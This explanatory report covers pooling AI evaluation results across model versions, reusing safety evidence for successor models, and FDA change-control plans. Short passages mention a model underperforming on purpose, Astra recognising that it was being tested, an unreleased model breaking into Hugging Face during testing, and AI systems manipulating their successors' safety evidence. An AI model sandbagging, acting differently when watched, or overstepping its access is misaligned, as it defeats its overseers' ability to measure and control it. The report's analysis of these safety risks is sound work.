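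A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that the true value differs from study to study:

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + εᵢ

The true values have mean μ and variance τ² (tau squared). Study i's true value differs from μ by uᵢ, and the study's chance error is εᵢ. Each study's weight becomes 1 ÷ (SEᵢ² + τ²). If τ is eight points, the study with the smaller standard error gets only 1.2 times the weight of the other (80 ÷ 68), because even a precise study measures only one of many true values.

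Suppose a developer releases three versions of a model with true error rates of 30%, 20% and 10%. Ten studies test each version, and each study has a standard error of two percentage points. Both methods give a pooled error rate of 20%. This is double the newest version's rate, and it will be further from the next version's rate if the improvement continues.

Readers can't tell from the margins of error that the combined average is far from the newest version's 10%. The 95% confidence interval is about 19.3% to 20.7% with fixed effects and 17% to 23% with random effects, and neither includes 10%. The random-effects interval measures how precisely the studies estimate the average, not how much the versions differ, so more studies of the same three versions would make it narrower.

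The average also depends on which versions researchers happened to test. If 20 of the 30 studies had tested the oldest version and five had tested each of the others, the pooled rate would be 25%, although the models would be the same. Since papers usually cover models well behind the newest ones, pooled error rates will tend to be too high for current models.

A prediction interval gives a better idea of the spread. Deeks and colleagues calculate it as:

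M ± t × √(τ² + SE(M)²)

M is the pooled average, SE(M) is its standard error, and t is a multiplier that is larger when there are fewer studies. In the example, the interval runs from about 3% to 37%. For GPT-4's sensitivity in the mental health review, it ran from 2% to 100%, so a new study could have found almost any sensitivity.

The example's interval includes 10%, but it is calculated as if the next model were a random draw from the same mixture. Under that assumption, a 30% error rate is as likely as a 10% one, even though the rate has fallen with each release. To use that trend, the analysis has to include the order of the versions.

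### A model with versions in it

A better analysis splits the variation into levels. Many papers report several results, for example one for each medical topic. These results share a set of prompts and a marking scheme, so the analysis groups them by study. Studies of the same snapshot also have something in common, so it groups studies by snapshot, and then snapshots by family. Finally, it adds a predictor x, such as the snapshot's release date or its score on a capability index:

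y = a + b × x + F + V + S + R + ε

The trend is a + b × x, where b is the average change for each extra year or index point. The other terms are departures from the trend, and each has its own variance:

| Term | What its variance measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F (family) | Differences between families that the predictor doesn't explain | Claude models make fewer errors than GPT models of the same capability |
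| V (snapshot) | Differences between snapshots of one family around the trend | An update makes a model unexpectedly worse at one task |
| S (study) | Differences between studies of the same snapshot | One team uses harder questions |
| R (result) | Differences between results within a study | A model does better in anatomy than in pathology |
| ε (chance) | Luck in which questions or patients the study included | 200 questions give a less precise score than 2,000 |

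When one study tests several snapshots, the analysis can include a term for the study and a term for each snapshot, without nesting the study within a snapshot. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), an experiment with 72 separately trained language models, used a similar structure. It included a term for each test question, because every condition used the same questions, and a term for each trained model, because answers from the same model are not independent.

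Leaving out the snapshot term can make the results look far more certain than they are. Suppose the true averages of a family's snapshots have a standard deviation of five points, and the results of studies of the same snapshot have a standard deviation of four. If 40 large studies all test one snapshot, an analysis that treats them as independent will give a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way (1.96 × 4 ÷ √40). That is fair for the snapshot's average, but the margin for the family's average should be about 9.9 points (1.96 × √(5² + 4² ÷ 40)) because the studies sampled only one snapshot. Running ten studies on each of four snapshots would cut that margin to 5.1 points with the same total number of studies.

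Release date is the easiest predictor to find, but it can mislead. GPT-6 Luna came out 19 days after GPT-6 Astra, so a trend by date would put OpenAI's low-cost model slightly ahead of its flagship. A capability index such as the ECI avoids this problem, at least for results that depend mainly on capability.

A changing mix of models can also create a false trend, as it could have in Queen and Zou's retest. *The One-Word Census* (2026) measured how unusual the one-word answers of 105 models were. To keep the mix of developers from affecting the result, it looked for a trend by release order within each of six developers' lines and found a modest one (a correlation of −0.27). Individual versions could be far from this trend. DeepSeek's score rose from 1.61 in one version to 3.23 in a later one, and its two newest models scored 1.89 and 1.81. The snapshot term is meant to capture such jumps.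 Release order still mixes large and small models, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

### Predicting the next version

To predict the true error rate of an untested model, the analyst extends the trend to that model's date or capability score. The prediction interval has to include the uncertainty in the trend and the snapshot variance, plus the family variance if the model comes from a new family. To predict the error rate that the next study will report, the analyst also adds the variances for studies, results and chance.

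The multiplier t now depends mainly on the number of versions, not the number of studies. With ten versions and a straight trend, it is about 2.3. With three, it is 12.7, because two points are enough to determine a line, which leaves only one for estimating how far versions stray from it.

The three error rates of 30%, 20% and 10% fall on a straight line, which predicts 0% for the fourth version and −10% for the fifth. Since an error rate can't be negative, statisticians usually fit the trend to the log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the error rate. A straight line on that scale predicts 5.6% for the fourth version and 2.9% for the fifth. Three data points can't show which scale is right. Even if the three rates were known exactly, the 95% prediction interval for the fourth version on the log-odds scale would run from about 0.4% to 44%.

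There are also reasons to expect the improvement to slow. The remaining errors are probably on the hardest questions, and some may be mistakes in the answer key. The developer may also design the next version to be cheaper rather than more accurate. Even if the fourth version answered all 200 questions correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 1.5% (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), which could matter a great deal in a hospital that asks it thousands of questions a week.

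Researchers can check a trend by writing down its predictions before testing another model. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) did this with four models outside its original set, and two of its four predictions failed. Four predictions are too few to estimate how often such predictions hold, but the failures would have been easy to miss if the researchers had added the new models to the old data and refitted the trend.

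### Meta-analyses that tested the version

The clearest evidence that versions matter comes from exam questions. *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions* (Cheverko, Mavrych and colleagues, 2026) combines 207 scores from 41 articles on basic medical subjects such as anatomy and physiology. The pooled accuracy was 59% for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, 82% for GPT-4, and 90% for the models from GPT-4o to o1. In a meta-regression, which estimates how much the characteristics of studies explain their results, model version explained 54.9% of the variation. No other characteristic tested, such as the source of the questions or whether the answers were likely to be online, explained more than 3%.

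The paper describes the newest group as more than six times as likely as GPT-3.5 to answer correctly, but that figure is an odds ratio. The newest group was about 1.5 times as likely to answer correctly (90% versus 59%). The 207 scores came from 41 articles, and the methods section doesn't describe any adjustment for scores from the same article, so the margins of error are probably too narrow. The 31-point gap would almost certainly remain statistically significant after a correction, but the finding that newer models do worse in pathology than in other subjects might not, because its p-value was already 0.04.

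Other study characteristics can matter more than the model version. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of GPT-based differential diagnostic accuracy* covers studies in which models diagnosed radiology cases. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high with newer versions as with GPT-3.5, about 3.4 times as high with text descriptions as with images (1 ÷ 0.29), and about 2.9 times as high for private cases as for public ones (1 ÷ 0.34).

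The same review found that the accuracy of "GPT-4" rose from 57% in 2023 to 71% in 2025. Zhang's argument would predict this rise if OpenAI had improved the model without changing its name. However, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 39% to 26% between 2024 and 2025. That drop is more likely to be due to harder cases or different prompts than to a worse model, and easier cases could equally have raised GPT-4's score.

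*Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* uses network meta-analysis, which treats each model version as a separate treatment and links them through studies that compared several. It ranks the versions by P-score, which reflects how likely a model is to be better than the others. OpenAI's o1 ranked first (0.968), followed by DeepSeek-R1 (0.923) and GPT-4o (0.837), while GPT-3.5 scored 0.167. This method avoids averaging over different models, but a P-score doesn't show how much better one model is than another. The ranking also can't include a model that nobody has tested yet, though a trend can offer a prediction for one.

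Small meta-analyses often can't separate the effect of the model version from the effects of other differences between studies. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covers 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from seven studies. On average, the two were about equally persuasive. The model, the topic and the format (a single message or a conversation) had no statistically significant effects individually, but together they explained 82% of the variation between studies.

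That 82% is weak evidence that the model matters. All five results for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came from single messages, and all three for Claude came from conversations. Only GPT-4 was tested in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its messages about health. The combined analysis also had to estimate five differences from 12 results, so it could have explained much of the variation by chance. Deeks and colleagues advise having at least ten studies for each characteristic.

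The best way to separate the effect of the model version from the effect of the test is to give several versions the same test. *Performance of generative artificial intelligence in oral and maxillofacial radiology* reports that GPT-3.5 got 40.3% of 149 Japanese exam questions right, GPT-4 got 67.8% and GPT-5 got 76.5%. The questions were identical, so their difficulty can't explain the rise, although some of them may have been in the later models' training data.

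The format of the test also has to stay the same across versions. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* tested GPT-4 and GPT-5 on a dental exam in two formats. GPT-4 got 82.8% right when asked the questions one at a time and 78.1% when given the whole test at once. GPT-5 got 84.3% and 80.9%, so it was ahead by 1.5 or 2.7 points. If one team had given GPT-4 the whole test and another had later asked GPT-5 the questions one at a time, anyone combining their results in a meta-analysis would have found a gain of 6.2 points and attributed it to the newer version.

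### Studies that don't name the version

No statistical method can recover a version that the original team didn't record. Zhang points out that publication dates narrow the options, because a paper from September 2023 can't have used a snapshot from that November. But a 2025 paper that names only "ChatGPT" could have tested any of several models. Guessing the version from the score, because newer models usually score higher, would assume the trend that the analysis is supposed to test.

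Reviewers can still find out how much it matters that some studies don't name the version they tested. Suppose ten studies of an old version have an average error rate of 30%, ten studies of a new version average 10%, and ten more that name no version also average 10%. If the unnamed studies all tested the new version, the gap between versions is 20 points. If they all tested the old version, the old version's average falls to 20% and the gap is only 10 points. The review should report both gaps. If its conclusion holds for only one of them, the studies can't support it.

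Teams can avoid the problem in future studies by planning together. *Prospective, collaborative approaches to meta-analysis* (Seidler, Godolphin and colleagues, 2026) describes meta-analyses in which researchers choose the studies and plan the analysis before anyone knows the results. Several AI teams could agree to record the exact model snapshot, use the same prompts and include the same older model in every study. That model would link their results, as a shared model links two benchmarks.

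### Updating the same analysis many times

Every update to a living review also increases the risk of mistaking a chance result for a real effect. LLAMA LIMA, the living meta-analysis of AI in mathematics teaching, is updated six times a year. Successive updates share most of their data, so this risk grows more slowly than it would with separate experiments.

Higgins, Whitehead and Simmonds (2010), in *Sequential methods for random-effects meta-analysis*, measured this in simulations. They simulated 5,000 meta-analyses of a treatment with no average effect, recalculated the 95% interval after each study, and counted how often every interval in the series included the true value. They repeated this for several methods and for different amounts of variation between studies:

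| Approximate number of studies planned | Usual intervals, no variation between studies | Usual intervals, large variation | Sequential boundaries, large variation | Boundaries with a Bayesian estimate of τ², large variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.2% | 64.0% | 77.7% | 83.7% |
| 10 | 84.7% | 64.9% | 85.9% | 87.8% |
| 20 | 80.7% | 67.0% | 90.5% | 90.8% |

With the usual method and about 20 studies, almost a fifth of the series had at least one wrong interval, even when there were no real differences between the studies. Large differences made this much worse because the first few studies gave a poor estimate of τ², the between-study variance. A review that mixes model versions is likely to have large differences between studies.

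Sequential boundaries reduce the risk by requiring stronger evidence at early updates. The reviewers decide in advance how small an effect they want to detect and what error rates they will accept, which determines the total information they need. In Higgins and colleagues' design, the pooled effect had to be about 4.5 standard errors from zero when a quarter of that information had been collected, 3.2 at half and 2.2 at the end. A small correction lowers these figures because reviewers check only at updates. The boundaries make an early fluke unlikely to end the search, but a real effect also takes longer to confirm.

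The total is hard to set for AI because nobody knows how many studies will appear before the model is replaced. *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis* (ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs no total. Its intervals extend about three standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96, and reviewers can update them as often as they like. In seven trials of whether a tuberculosis vaccine protected health workers from COVID-19, the vaccinated group's infection rate was 0.98 times that of the control group. The usual interval would have been 0.83 to 1.16, and the wider one was 0.76 to 1.27.

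The wider intervals also allow for early results influencing which studies exist. *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis* (ter Schure, Grünwald and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a significant positive first study always leads to a second, but a non-significant one does so only a tenth of the time. Even if the treatment has no effect, the first studies that get a follow-up will overestimate its effect by about half a standard error on average. The same could happen in AI if other teams follow up surprising failures but not unremarkable results.

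Bayesian updating starts from a prior, which describes how plausible different effects are before the data arrive, and revises it with each new study. Suppose the reviewers' prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the first studies show an effect of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.2. The updated estimate is 0.2, halfway between zero and 0.4, and the probability that the effect is positive is 92%. With a prior that treated all effects as equally plausible, it would be 98%. The sceptical prior therefore makes an early fluke less convincing, and the prior's influence fades as studies accumulate.

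Sequential boundaries limit how often reviewers will report an effect that doesn't exist, provided they follow the plan and estimate the variation between studies well. Bayesian probabilities mean the same thing however many times the analysis is updated, but they are only as reliable as the prior, and ter Schure and colleagues warn that convenient "noninformative" priors don't guarantee a low error rate. Higgins and colleagues got their best results by combining the two approaches, using sequential boundaries for the effect and a prior only for τ². All of these methods need more studies to reach a firm conclusion, and *Statistical methods for reliably updating meta-analyses* suggests that they may not be worth the added complexity for reviews that are updated infrequently.

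Corrections for repeated updating protect against being misled by chance while the true value stays the same, but in the example it fell from 30% to 10%. A living review of AI therefore needs the version terms as well. A Bayesian analysis can include both by letting the true value drift between versions, which gives older results less weight. The reviewers then have to state how much they expect the true value to change with each release, and data from three or four versions will do little to correct a bad guess.

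## Carrying safety evidence over to a successor model

Before releasing a new model, a developer also has to decide how much the old model's safety results still count. Repeating every safety test takes time, because some require experts to attack the model by hand or scientists to run laboratory studies. Developers therefore rely partly on evidence from the old model. They may argue that the new model is no more capable of the dangerous task, that the old safeguards still work on it, or that its behaviour on a bridging test is not worse by more than a stated margin.

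### No more capable than the last model

If an old model couldn't help a beginner make a biological weapon, and its successor is no better at the relevant biology, the successor can't help either. Until recently, this was most of the argument for releasing a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, says that OpenAI's confidence in its models' safety had until then come from the models' own limitations.

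The argument works only if the old model was correctly judged safe, the tests measure the dangerous ability itself, the developer has elicited the new model's full capabilities, and both models are released under similar conditions. A model that was safe behind an API may not be safe once anyone can download and retrain it.

Similar overall scores are not enough to justify applying one model's safety evidence to its successor. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were almost level on a general capability index, so anyone relying on that index would have expected them to be about equally dangerous. But Astra was far better at exploiting recent software flaws. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company could not rule out that Astra had critical abilities in cyberattacks. By 1 September, it had run more tests and concluded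 that Astra did have them, a rating it had never given a model before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

A low score on a dangerous task can also come from weak testing. To draw out a model's full ability, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses, using the model's highest settings and the best available software. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better tools and prompts. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in the public record of changes to its safety policy that some of its earlier tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. If a developer tests two models in the same weak way, both may look harmless. A model might also underperform on purpose.

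OpenAI applies the argument to models that it derives from others. A model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. If a model is below that threshold, versions of it that are distilled (trained to imitate it), fine-tuned or quantized ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to believe that they are significantly more capable. The rule makes sense for quantization, which only stores the same weights less precisely. Fine-tuning is riskier, because it can teach a model more chemistry. The rule doesn't cover models distilled from Astra, because Astra is over the threshold.

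Anthropic's first policy was meant to cover successor models in advance. It called for a buffer large enough that a model that passed the tests would still be below the dangerous level after a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It had relied on rough predictions instead.

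By 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out dangerous abilities even in the model it was testing. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but warned that such judgements were becoming more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. A fixed reference model is useful because ten successive models could each be only slightly more capable than the one before, but the tenth would be clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

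### Old safeguards on a new model

Once a model can do a dangerous task, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will prevent harm. These safeguards include training the model to refuse, filters that read requests and answers, and monitoring for suspicious behaviour. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing, because it expects to reuse many existing safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to filters at least as robust as the first ones it used against chemical and biological weapons.

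Even if a filter works equally well with the successor, the overall system may be less safe, because safety also depends on the model behind the filter. Suppose the filter misses 2% of attacks, and the old model complies with 5% of those. Then 0.1% of all attacks succeed (0.02 × 0.05). If the successor complies with 50% of the attacks the filter misses, 1% of all attacks succeed. If the successor is also better at the harmful task, each successful attack can do more damage.

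The argument also assumes that the developer runs the safeguard on the new model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had left out a safeguard, monitoring, because it underestimated what the model could do.

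OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models at least as capable as Sol. The monitoring system checks every token, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and requires about 20% more computing. This rule depends less on predicting what each new model might do, but OpenAI must still judge whether a model is at least as capable as Sol.

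### Detectors that fail on the next version

Even a safeguard that is switched on may not detect a new model's output. *EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem by testing 14 detectors of AI-written text on 29 versions of seven model families. For each version, it used five collections of writing, including news stories, biomedical answers and social media posts, each with 150 human texts and 150 AI texts.

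They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. Here are the averages for two well-known detectors:

| Older and newer version | Fast-DetectGPT | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.91 to 0.65 | 0.84 to 0.82 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.85 to 0.76 | 0.80 to 0.73 |
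| GPT-4o, May and November 2024 | 0.80 to 0.73 | 0.79 to 0.75 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 and April 2024 | 0.78 to 0.77 | 0.83 to 0.76 |
| Qwen1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 to 0.83 | 0.71 to 0.73 |

Fast-DetectGPT's score fell most on academic writing, from 0.94 with the older Claude Haiku to 0.46 with the newer one, which is slightly worse than guessing. RADAR's score improved on the same texts. A school that had validated Fast-DetectGPT on the older Haiku would have had no warning of this drop, and it could not have inferred Fast-DetectGPT's performance from a good result for RADAR.

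Twelve of the 14 detectors did worse, on average, on changed models. Those averages include versions of Llama 2 that other developers had fine-tuned or pruned (made smaller by removing parts), so they don't only measure the effect of a developer releasing a successor. On the Llama 3 family, 12 of the 14 did slightly better, but some of the newer models were much smaller than the original, and their text was easier to detect. Fast-DetectGPT scored about one point lower on Llama 3.3 than on Llama 3.1, both with 70 billion weights, but that difference could be due to chance.

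The results from these detectors are only indirect evidence about safety filters. Many detectors rely on statistical patterns in wording, whereas a filter against biological weapons looks for dangerous content, which may change less from one model to the next. But the results do show that a developer can't assume a tool will still work on a new version of a model, even one sold under nearly the same name.

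Data from an older model still had some value. When Yu and colleagues added text from the first GPT-4 version to one detector's training data, its score on the November 2023 version rose from 0.81 to 0.86. The same method raised its score on GPT-4o by only about 0.01.

### No worse by a stated margin

A developer can compare behaviour directly by giving both models the same bridging test. Medical researchers call this design a non-inferiority trial and use it when a new treatment only has to be about as good as the old one. They state in advance how much worse the new treatment may be, then check whether the data rule out a larger shortfall.

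Suppose an old model and its successor each comply with 20 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the developer will accept a rise in this rate of at most one percentage point. The observed difference is zero, with a standard error of 0.63 points (√(2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 1,000)). The 95% upper limit is 1.03 points (1.645 × 0.63), so the successor fails because it could be more than one point worse. With 2,000 requests per model and the same rates, the limit would be 0.73 points and the successor would pass.

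A developer can't replace this check by reporting no statistically significant difference between the models. If the old model complied with 2 of 100 requests and the new one with 6, the difference wouldn't be significant, but the new model could be about 8.5 percentage points worse. Smaller tests are less likely to detect a real difference, so this standard would give developers an incentive to test less.

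The comparison also requires the same configuration for both models, and a test on which both behave as they would in real use. Astra mentioned being tested so often that Apollo Research gave little weight to its good behaviour. If a successor recognises tests more often than the old model, it could pass a non-inferiority test and still behave worse in use.

Small declines can also add up. Suppose the tests are very large and each of six successors complies half a percentage point more often than the model before it. If the test allows a one-point increase over the previous model, all six can pass while the compliance rate rises from 2% to 5%. Comparing every successor with the same early model would catch this, but only while someone can still run that model. A fixed upper limit on the rate would also catch it.

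### What a run of clean tests shows

For the most serious failures, developers hope to see none at all. If a model fails a proportion p of the time, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 3,000 tests and no failures, the limit is 0.1%, which would still allow 1,000 failures in a million requests like those in the test. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

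The tests have to be independent, and tests of AI systems often aren't. A developer might take 30 jailbreaks and reword each one 100 times. If all the rewordings of a jailbreak succeed or fail together, the 3,000 tests contain only as much information as 30, so the limit is about 10%.

The tests also have to resemble the prompts the model will get in use. This is hard for deliberate misuse, because attackers look for requests that the developer didn't try. Once one attacker finds a jailbreak, others can copy it, and the failure rate in use can be far above any limit the developer calculated from its own prompts.

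### Counting old tests at a discount

Suppose the old model passed all 3,000 tests, but the developer can afford only 600 on the successor. If the successor passes all 600, those tests alone give a limit of 0.5% (3 ÷ 600). The developer could also count each old test as a fifth of a new one. The 3,000 old tests then act like 600 new ones, making 1,200 in total, and the limit falls to 0.25%. (Statisticians call this method a power prior, because it raises the probability of the old data to a power, here 0.2.)

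| Weight given to each old test | Effective number of tests | 95% upper limit on failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0.50% |
| 0.1 | 900 | 0.33% |
| 0.2 | 1,200 | 0.25% |
| 0.5 | 2,100 | 0.14% |
| 1 | 3,600 | 0.08% |

The same 600 new tests can therefore support a limit anywhere from 0.08% to 0.5%, depending on how much weight the developer chose to give the old tests. No formula determines that weight. A high weight might be reasonable if both models sit behind the same filter and the failure depends mostly on the filter. If the developer has retrained the model's refusals, old tests of those refusals deserve very little weight. To help choose a weight, the developer could check how much failure rates changed each time it replaced a model, but it would have only a few replacements to learn from, and the next one might involve a new way of training.

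The discounted limit is also less reliable than an ordinary one. If the successor's true failure rate is just above 0.25%, it will still pass all 600 tests about 22% of the time (0.9975⁶⁰⁰), and the developer will wrongly put the rate below 0.25%. With an ordinary 95% limit, that mistake would happen at most 5% of the time. The tighter limit depends on assuming that the two models are alike, so a developer should publish the limit at several weights, including zero.

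When old and new results conflict, the old ones should count for less. Suppose the successor fails 3 of its 600 tests. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the highest rate that the old tests left plausible, three or more failures would occur only about 2% of the time, so the models probably differ. If the developer kept the old tests' weight at 0.2, it would report an upper limit of about 0.65%, half of the 1.3% that the new tests support on their own, and tests on the outgoing model would make the successor's failures look less worrying.

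To prevent this, the developer could write down a rule before testing. For example, it could drop the old tests if the new results would have less than a 5% chance of occurring at the old limit. It shouldn't give the old tests more weight just because the new results agree with them, since a successor with a failure rate of 0.3%, three times the old limit, would still pass all 600 tests about one time in six.

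### When the companies retest

Early safety policies tied new tests to increases in computing power and to time elapsed. OpenAI's 2023 draft called for tests at least every time effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic's first policy set the interval at a fourfold increase or three months. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for tests after a sixfold increase or three months of progress in fine-tuning. Based on effective compute alone, a sixteenfold increase would have meant four rounds of tests at OpenAI, two at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind.

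*A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* favoured the smaller step in compute because one ability, learning from examples in the prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase. Something else might conceivably change the risks over a threefold increase or less. But even a small step misses improvements that need little extra compute. By 2025, OpenAI was reporting that advances in reasoning could produce new abilities with less training than before, and that it was therefore releasing models more often.

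Fixed dates caused a different problem, which was pressure to rush the tests. Anthropic finished one round three days after its three-month deadline and said the delay had allowed better testing. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A six-month interval would now span several generations of OpenAI's models.

The more recent policies rely on judgement about whether something important has changed:

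| Policy | What calls for new work | What can carry over |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | Every frontier model for public release, and any update that could plausibly cross a threshold without suitable safeguards | Existing safeguards, and the verdict on a parent model for most versions derived from it |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | Signs that the last assessment no longer holds, and a check every six months | The existing report, if one of three exceptions applies |
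| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) | Risk Reports across deployed models, with extra updates on individual models | Safeguards, provided they stay at least as robust |

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework called for another assessment when a later version had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. In its industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so developers would not need a new one for each release.

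OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to meet legal requirements, has the most detailed exceptions. At the six-month check, OpenAI won't update its report on a model if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the company plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model "similarly safe or safer". OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model.

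The exception for an upcoming release saves work on a report that will soon describe an old model. But people may keep using that model for years, as they did with GPT-4, and attackers may find new ways to misuse it meanwhile. The exception for unchanged capabilities has a similar weakness, because a new jailbreak can make a model more dangerous without making it more capable. OpenAI separately commits to an update if a serious incident or a riskier use undermines the earlier assessment, but this protects the public only if someone notices the incident or use.

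Rules based on judgement can catch a sudden jump in ability that a compute threshold would miss, but they are much harder for outsiders to check. Anyone with the training records could work out whether compute had doubled, but two careful people could disagree about whether a change is "material". OpenAI also gives no numerical margin for "similarly safe". In August 2026, it announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because the old version no longer fitted the systems it was building. It would be useful to add a margin for each important failure.

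It can also be unclear which published results are new. In Astra's system card, OpenAI avoids this problem for the tests it reran on older models. A developer that reuses an old result should name the model tested and the date of the test, so that readers don't mistake the result for a measurement of the new model.

### Safety cases that change with the evidence

A safety case brings all of this evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers already use safety cases in industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release.

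The structure helps when a model changes, because the developer can go through the case claim by claim. A case that a model won't help beginners make biological weapons might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence from the old model | What to do for the successor |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks dangerous requests | 3,000 clean tests | Run 600 new tests and count the old ones at a discount |
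| The model refuses what the filter misses | Attacks by outside experts | Repeat them, because training has changed the refusals |
| Staff ban repeat offenders within a day | Records of past cases | Keep the records, but check whether staff can handle more alerts |

A successor can also make the whole safety argument obsolete. Anthropic expects that the case for ruling out sabotage by AI systems may at first be simple and rely heavily on what the models can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the case will have to rely on monitoring, restrictions on what the models can change, and evidence that they aren't inclined to deceive.

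OpenAI had to make a similar change for Astra within weeks. After 7 August it could no longer argue that the model lacked critical abilities in cyberattacks, so evidence that earlier models were too weak to be dangerous was no longer useful. When it released Astra on 3 September, it had to rely on safeguards instead.

A good safety case should therefore state what would make it fail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires the company to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. These conditions could trigger an update to the safety case. For example, the case above could lapse if the successor complied with more than 5% of the attacks that got past the filter.

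In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended safety cases from release to training. The company now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because the new complexity at each level of capability makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases alongside reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and before release.

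Reviews at each stage give OpenAI several chances to notice that old evidence no longer applies, but OpenAI still has to decide how much that evidence should count. A new round of training can affect almost any of a model's behaviours, so an AI developer has to test which ones have changed, whereas an aircraft engineer who changes a wing can list the parts that stay the same.

The evidence may also depend on earlier models. Anthropic warns that AI systems used inside AI companies could have the opportunity to manipulate their successors' training and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. A safety case should therefore record which models wrote the tests, marked the answers or analysed the results. If one of those models later proves unreliable, the developer will know which parts of the successors' safety cases to recheck.

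## How regulators rely on evidence about a changing product

A regulator also has to judge how well test results from an old version apply to a new one, usually with less information than the developer has. Suppose a company makes a program to find blood clots in lung scans, and a regulator approves it in March after reading the test results. If the company retrains the program in June and again in September, hospitals in October are using a version the regulator has not reviewed.

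Lawmakers have three main ways to regulate a product that keeps changing. They can require approval of each version, which means the evidence closely matches the product on sale but patients must wait for improvements. They can let the regulator approve a plan in advance that lists the permitted changes and the tests each must pass. Or they can let the company change its product without asking and require it to report at fixed intervals, after important changes, and after accidents.

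### Approving a plan for change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally required a new application for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) argues that this made updates so slow and expensive that hospitals kept using obsolete systems. It cites a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices had reported an update with new data. Cost is probably not the only reason, since many of the devices had been on sale for only a few years and may not have needed retraining yet.

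In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced a version from December 2024. Both versions recommend a plan in three parts.

The first part describes the changes, which for the clot detector might be retraining it each year on new scans and making it work with two more types of scanner. The law firm King & Spalding points out that under the FDA's 2024 draft for devices in general, the maker should list only a few specific changes that it can test, not everything it might ever want to do.

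The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the program, measure its performance and deliver the update. It includes pass marks fixed in advance. For example, a new version might have to find at least 90% of clots and raise no more false alarms than the old one. The FDA says the test scans should be independent of the training scans, represent the patients the device is for, and generally come from different hospitals.

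In the third part, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will limit the risks. For instance, retraining on scans from one large hospital could make the program better there and worse elsewhere.

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device. Once it has approved both, the maker can retrain the program, run the agreed tests and release the new version without applying again. If the new version fails the tests, the maker should record the failure and keep the old version in use.

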